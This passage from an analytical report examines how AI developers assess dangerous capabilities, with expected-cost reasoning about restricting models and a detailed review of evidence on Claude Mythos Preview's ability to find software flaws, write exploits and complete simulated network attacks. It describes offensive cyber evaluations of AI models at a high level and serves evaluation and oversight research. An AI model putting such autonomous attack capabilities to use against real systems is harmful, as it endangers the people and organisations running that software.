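Developers can also use their competitors as the baseline. In its February report, Anthropic estimated how much risk its models added to the risk from other companies' models. It also estimated what the risk would be if every company had models and practices like its own. The second estimate is an important check on the first, because if five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that it added little to the danger from the other four.

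### Who should have to prove what

The case for precaution is that missing a harmful capability would be worse than running unnecessary tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to test too many models in depth for this reason. Waiting for a proper baseline can also be harmful if people are already using the model.

The argument for restraint in calling a model dangerous is that false alarms also harm people. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, other organisations had to protect their software without a tool that is good at finding flaws. A claim of unprecedented danger can also advertise a product, which is why some critics accused Anthropic of hype. And if developers raise the alarm over every model, people may ignore a warning about one that is dangerous.

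A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose restricting the newer model costs society $5 million a month, or $60 million a year. If the model is dangerous, leaving it unrestricted causes $500 million of harm a month, or $6 billion a year. Testers could spend one month running the older model under the new conditions to find out whether the newer one is dangerous. For simplicity, assume the test is always right and restriction prevents all the harm.

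| Decision for the coming year | Cost if harmless | Cost if dangerous | Expected cost at a 5% chance of danger | Expected cost at a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 0 | 6,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Restrict without testing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Restrict for a month while testing | 5 | 60 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Release and test for a month | 0 | 555 | 27.8 | 2.8 |

(Costs are in millions of dollars. In the last two rows, the developer restricts the model for the rest of the year if the test shows that it is dangerous.)

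Without a test, restricting a model is the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above 60/6,000, or 1%. A developer can therefore be right to restrict a model that is almost certainly harmless. But it can't make this choice using a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%", because that answer covers both the 5% and the 0.5% in the table.

In this example, testing involves a much smaller loss than either permanent choice. At a 5% chance of danger, people should not have the model during the test, but at 0.5%, releasing it in the meantime is slightly better.

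The advantage of testing depends on the quality of the test. When the chance of danger is 5%, the expected cost of restricting the model for a month and then following the test result rises from $7.8 million to about $62 million if the test misses one dangerous model in five. That is slightly more than the expected cost of restricting the model for the whole year. A re-test with poor elicitation may be worse than no re-test if it leads the developer to lift a sensible precaution.

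Restriction costs more if a false alarm damages trust. Suppose a false alarm does another $60 million of harm by making people less likely to act on a later, genuine warning. The break-even chance of danger then rises from 1% to about 2%. Someone who expects little harm from the system and a large loss of trust will demand much stronger evidence than someone who expects the reverse, even if both interpret the test results the same way.

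Developers lose sales when they restrict a model, while other people suffer most of the harm if they fail to restrict it. Developers may also gain attention by making a model sound powerful. Outsiders therefore have reason to be careful with both alarming and reassuring claims that only the developer can check. Mowshowitz assumed that Anthropic had published its best arguments for low misalignment risk. They were weaker than he had expected, so he became modestly less confident that the risk was low.

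The burden of proof should depend on what the developer wants to do or claim. A small chance of serious harm can justify a temporary restriction, but a statement that the new model is more dangerous needs evidence that N is greater than O. A statement that risk is very low needs evidence that could have shown otherwise, and METR found that the February survey did not provide such evidence.

### What developers would need to publish

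Some missing information is easy to overlook because the published table has no empty cells. In the February report, Anthropic's column for Opus 4.6 gives the older Opus 4's result in the bioweapon trial, because Anthropic never ran that trial with Opus 4.6. For one virology task, the column gives the score of Sonnet 4.5, which did better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic labels both substitutions. Using the higher virology score is cautious, since it overstates what Opus 4.6 could do. The trial result may understate it, because Opus 4.6 is newer and generally more capable than Opus 4. Anyone who later uses the column as a baseline for Opus 4.6 would be relying on results from at least three models.

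Surveys need as much documentation as automated tests. METR recommended that Anthropic describe what access the participants had to the model and for how long. Some of the use that staff described involved earlier checkpoints of Opus 4.6, so people may have been judging different versions. A later team would also need the exact questions, everyone's first answers, and any answers that changed after a conversation. METR received the questions privately, but the public report contains only a summary.

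For automated tests, the most useful addition would be the result of every attempt at every task, along with the checkpoint, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts allowed. Later evaluators could then rerun only some of the tasks and still compare the models on the same tasks. Separate counts of refusals would let others calculate an upper bound like the one for GPT-5.4 on ExploitGym.

METR also suggested publishing measures that don't saturate, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time and its spending on different parts of AI research. These could show an acceleration that staff had missed, though they would not show whether one model was more dangerous than another.

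Finally, developers could check whether their staff's forecasts come true. If people gave percentages, Anthropic could wait three months and score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. For an event that didn't happen, a forecast of 10% would score 0.01 and a forecast of 40% would score 0.16, where lower is better. The answer "below 50%" can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a single probability. Over several generations of models, the scores would show whose judgement deserves more weight when tests can't settle the question.

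## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to participants in Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits for them. They said it often needed no human help after the first instruction, and that Anthropic engineers with no security training had used it to get working exploits overnight.

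Finding a flaw, exploiting it and carrying out a whole attack unaided are different skills, and the later evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Anthropic's comparisons in April

Anthropic did offer some comparisons with its earlier models. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox and gained partial control in another 29 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. If the 181 exploits came from the 250 attempts in the formal Firefox test, the success rate was 72%. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, so the result mainly shows that Mythos Preview could exploit a flaw reliably.

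The other comparison covered more software. Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects. It graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from level 1 to level 5, where level 5 means full control of the program's behaviour. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

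A model has to find a flaw to cause any crash, so the low levels are closer to a test of discovery and the top level is closer to a test of exploitation. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6, but at the top level it succeeded ten times and Opus 4.6 never did. If the two models were equally able, the chance that all ten successes would come from Mythos Preview is about one in 1,000.

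The most striking examples in the announcement had no such baseline. Carlini and colleagues explained that Mythos Preview mostly saturated the existing tests, so they had it search real software for new flaws. Because the flaws were new, the model couldn't have memorised the answers, but nobody knows what an older model would have found in the same search. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about 1,000 runs costing under $20,000 in total turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. A baseline would require the same 1,000 runs with Opus 4.6. In May, Cheng and colleagues called these searches qualitative evaluations, a substitute for harder public exploit tests that didn't yet exist.

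Outsiders could check very little of this. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its documents, which can later prove that it had the documents at the time but not how serious the flaws were. Its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but Anthropic had filtered the reports first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, objects that without the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, readers can't tell whether the published examples are representative.

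### Could older models find the same flaws?

Several security companies tried to supply the missing baseline by testing other models on the flaws Anthropic had made public. All of them sell tools for finding flaws, so they, like Anthropic, had a commercial interest in the result.

The best-known attempt came from AISLE. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the one function that contained a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, and another came close.

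AISLE gave the models a lot of help by selecting the right function in advance, describing how it fitted into the wider program and, for OpenBSD, telling them which kind of behaviour to consider. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a fully automatic search. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way, so the expertise built into the scaffold matters more than the model.

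A critic then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE followed up by testing more models, giving six of them both versions three times each. These six reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

False alarms matter far more in a search of a whole program than in a test of one selected function. Let p be the share of functions that contain a flaw, h the chance that a model reports a real flaw and f the chance that it reports one in sound code. Then

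share of alarms that are real = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed. In AISLE's test, the share of flawed functions flagged (h) was 1 and the share of sound functions flagged (f) was 2/3. At those rates, a reviewer would have to check about 667 alarms to find the one flaw. Ordinary functions would probably cause fewer false alarms than a repaired one, which closely resembles the flawed version. But even if f were 5%, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real flaw.

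AISLE answered the complaint about selected code by building an automatic scanner. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the scanner detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests with equally small models, without anyone selecting the function for them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a penetration tester, points out that the company doesn't appear to have claimed the same for the harder OpenBSD flaw.

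Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test that gave the models less help. Vidoc chose the file, but the model divided it into parts. A separate copy of the model examined each part and could read the rest of the program. The FreeBSD flaw was in part 30 of 42. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found it in all three attempts, and also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Neither model fully identified the flaws in two other programs.

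Each file cost less than $30 to scan, so scanning 1,000 files would cost less than $30,000, which is close to what Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD search. A well-organised search with Opus 4.6 could therefore plausibly have found some of the same flaws for similar money.

But the outcome depends heavily on how the search is organised. For Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), five models each made eight attempts to find the flaw in a whole file, and eight more with only the flawed function. No model reliably identified either flaw from the whole file. The results for Opus 4.6 can be set beside Vidoc's:

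| What Opus 4.6 received | OpenBSD flaw | FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A file divided into parts (Vidoc) | Found in 3 of 3 attempts | Found in 3 of 3 |
| The whole file at once (Semgrep) | Missed in 8 of 8 | Right function in 7 of 8, but never as its main finding |
| Only the flawed function (Semgrep) | Fully explained in 1 of 8, partly in 7 | Partly explained in 8 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts in Vidoc's set-up, but in none of the eight where Semgrep gave it the whole file. If its chance of success were the same in both, a split like this would arise only once in 165 times. The workflow must account for much of the difference, although the two companies also graded answers differently. Semgrep's claim that models need "extremely revealing hints" is therefore too strong, and so is any claim that Opus 4.6 could have found the flaw simply by being pointed at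 the code.

Nobody ran Mythos Preview in any of these set-ups. The replications also used only flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, so the older models could at best match it. The replications are good evidence that other models could also recognise such flaws, which weakens the claim of a leap in discovery. But they can't show how many flaws each model would find in unfamiliar code on the same budget.

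They also do little to test the claim about exploitation. Vidoc didn't attempt the full FreeBSD exploit, and AISLE asked its models only to describe how they would write one. None of the answers included the method that Mythos Preview had used to overcome the main obstacle. Several included other methods, which AISLE didn't test. Fort himself suggests that this creative step may be what distinguishes Mythos Preview.

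### AISI's simulated networks

AISI gave Mythos Preview and older models the same test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A second simulated network included industrial control systems.

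| Model | First network completed | Average steps, out of 32 | Second network completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not reported | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not reported | 3 of 10 |

These results support the claim that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at carrying out long attacks unaided. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two models had the same underlying success rate. That probability is about 0.01 for the later checkpoint's six completions against none for Opus 4.6. It is 0.21 for the early checkpoint's three against none, so the completions alone would have been weak evidence in April. The six extra steps on average also supported the claim.

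The evidence for a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is much weaker. If the two models were equally capable, the probability of a gap at least as large as six completions against three would be about 0.37, so chance could easily explain it. AISI would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 60% and 30%. Adding the second network makes the totals nine of 20 against three of 20 and lowers the probability to about 0.08, which is only suggestive.

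AISI had given the models access to the network and told them to attack it. There were no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked equal

GPT-5.5 was soon available to the public, and some people argued that it matched Mythos Preview. On the first network, it did match the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. That checkpoint's results had appeared under the same name as the stronger version that Project Glasswing's partners were using. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump between versions of one model, without any new release.

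Saturated tests added to the impression that the models were equal. Epoch AI notes that leading models succeed on more than 95% of CyberGym tasks when any crash counts as a success. Part of the difference between their official scores may therefore come from how they interpret the test's unclear instructions, which has little to do with how dangerous they are.

Many of the tests also measured skills other than those Anthropic had emphasised. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* accepts that GPT-5.5 was about as good at most cyber tasks, but argues that the comparisons covered general hacking or already known flaws. Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. It also did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on a test by the security company XBOW, in which models had to find flaws in websites from their source code alone. This is one of the few results that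 directly support a lead in finding flaws, although Epoch AI couldn't confirm the details of the test.

XBOW also thought that GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it cost much less. Both judgements can be right. If an expensive model finds 12 flaws for $1,000 and a cheap one finds eight for $100, the expensive model is more capable on that test, but someone with $1,000 might find more by running the cheap one ten times, though those runs might also find the same eight again.

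Sceptics added that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe had followed. That would be reassuring about Mythos Preview only if the two models were equally good at writing exploits and had similar safeguards. But OpenAI's default filters had blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts to write exploits on ExploitGym, so its public record is weak evidence of what an unfiltered model could do.

### The critics and curl

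The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos Preview was an ordinary step forward. Language models had been exploiting known flaws since GPT-4, and Anthropic had already announced that Opus 4.6 had found over 500 unknown ones. The new announcement differed mainly in raising that number to thousands. He considered the new model's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym solid but incremental progress.

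Newport was right that finding unknown flaws was not a new kind of ability. The change from 500 to thousands doesn't show how much better the new model was, because the two counts weren't matched for the amount of searching. CyberGym was a poor choice for measuring the gap, for the reasons above, and it also doesn't test whether a model can turn a crash into a working attack.

He also cited a collection of sceptical reactions by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies. One was that the Firefox attack worked only with some common defences switched off. That objection fairly limits what can be concluded from the 181 exploits, but ExploitBench later tested models with the browser engine's own defences on, and Mythos Preview still outperformed every other model.

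Newport cited three seemingly independent findings that came largely from one test of selected code, Fort's experiment at AISLE. He listed that experiment separately from a statement by the head of Hugging Face that small models recovered much of the same analysis. A reader replied that they were the same experiment, and the quoted wording does match Fort's post. Newport then added Schneier's view that people didn't need Mythos Preview to find these flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Schneier had relied mainly on AISLE's work when he called the model hype, and that he apparently advises the company.

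The strongest evidence for the sceptics came from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the report in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that weren't security flaws, with hardly any false alarms among them.

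Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 repairs in the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than those tools had, and concluded that the excitement was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos Preview might do much better on other programs.

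Later events weaken the common reply that curl had so few flaws left that no model could have found many. Within weeks, curl had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, as outside researchers using AI sent in more than one report a day. Most of those flaws were probably in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned. But this doesn't show that the researchers' models were better either, because a single scan is a small effort next to a month of work by many researchers.

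In April, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws and attributed 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 and reported 112 bugs, all of them real. Mythos Preview found more flaws even though fewer easy ones were left, which is evidence that it is better at finding them, unless the second search was much larger. Nobody has published how much effort went into each search, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from the model.

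*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, a later test by the vendor Semgrep, ranked Mythos Preview 15th out of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found. The test covered one class of flaw, which lets users reach other people's data. An earlier Claude model found 69% more of these flaws than Mythos Preview did. But Semgrep graded Mythos Preview with an AI judge and the others by fixed rules, and had run Mythos Preview in a product designed to look for many kinds of flaw at once. Because of these differences, the size of the gap means little, but the ranking is still a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was better at finding every kind of flaw.

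### Epoch AI's split verdict

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills. It judged that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits and much better at it than GPT-5.5. Most of Epoch's seven-month estimate came from that skill.

Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding security flaws. It thought Mythos Preview might be as good as an elite security researcher, but earlier models had already been very good, and extra spending on searches could explain the jump in recorded flaws.

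Epoch AI suggested that any practical advantage in discovery probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. Skill at exploitation helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Cloudflare, one of the partners, also reported few false alarms. In a small counterexample, three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl were false alarms, and nobody has yet published a false-alarm rate for the unfiltered output.

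The best-supported part of Anthropic's original claim is therefore the model's skill at writing exploits, which was also the company's main reason for restricting access. The thousands of newly discovered flaws highlighted in April are much weaker evidence of a leap in ability. Epoch AI nevertheless rejected the view that the model's abilities were just hype. It expected that if such a model became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.
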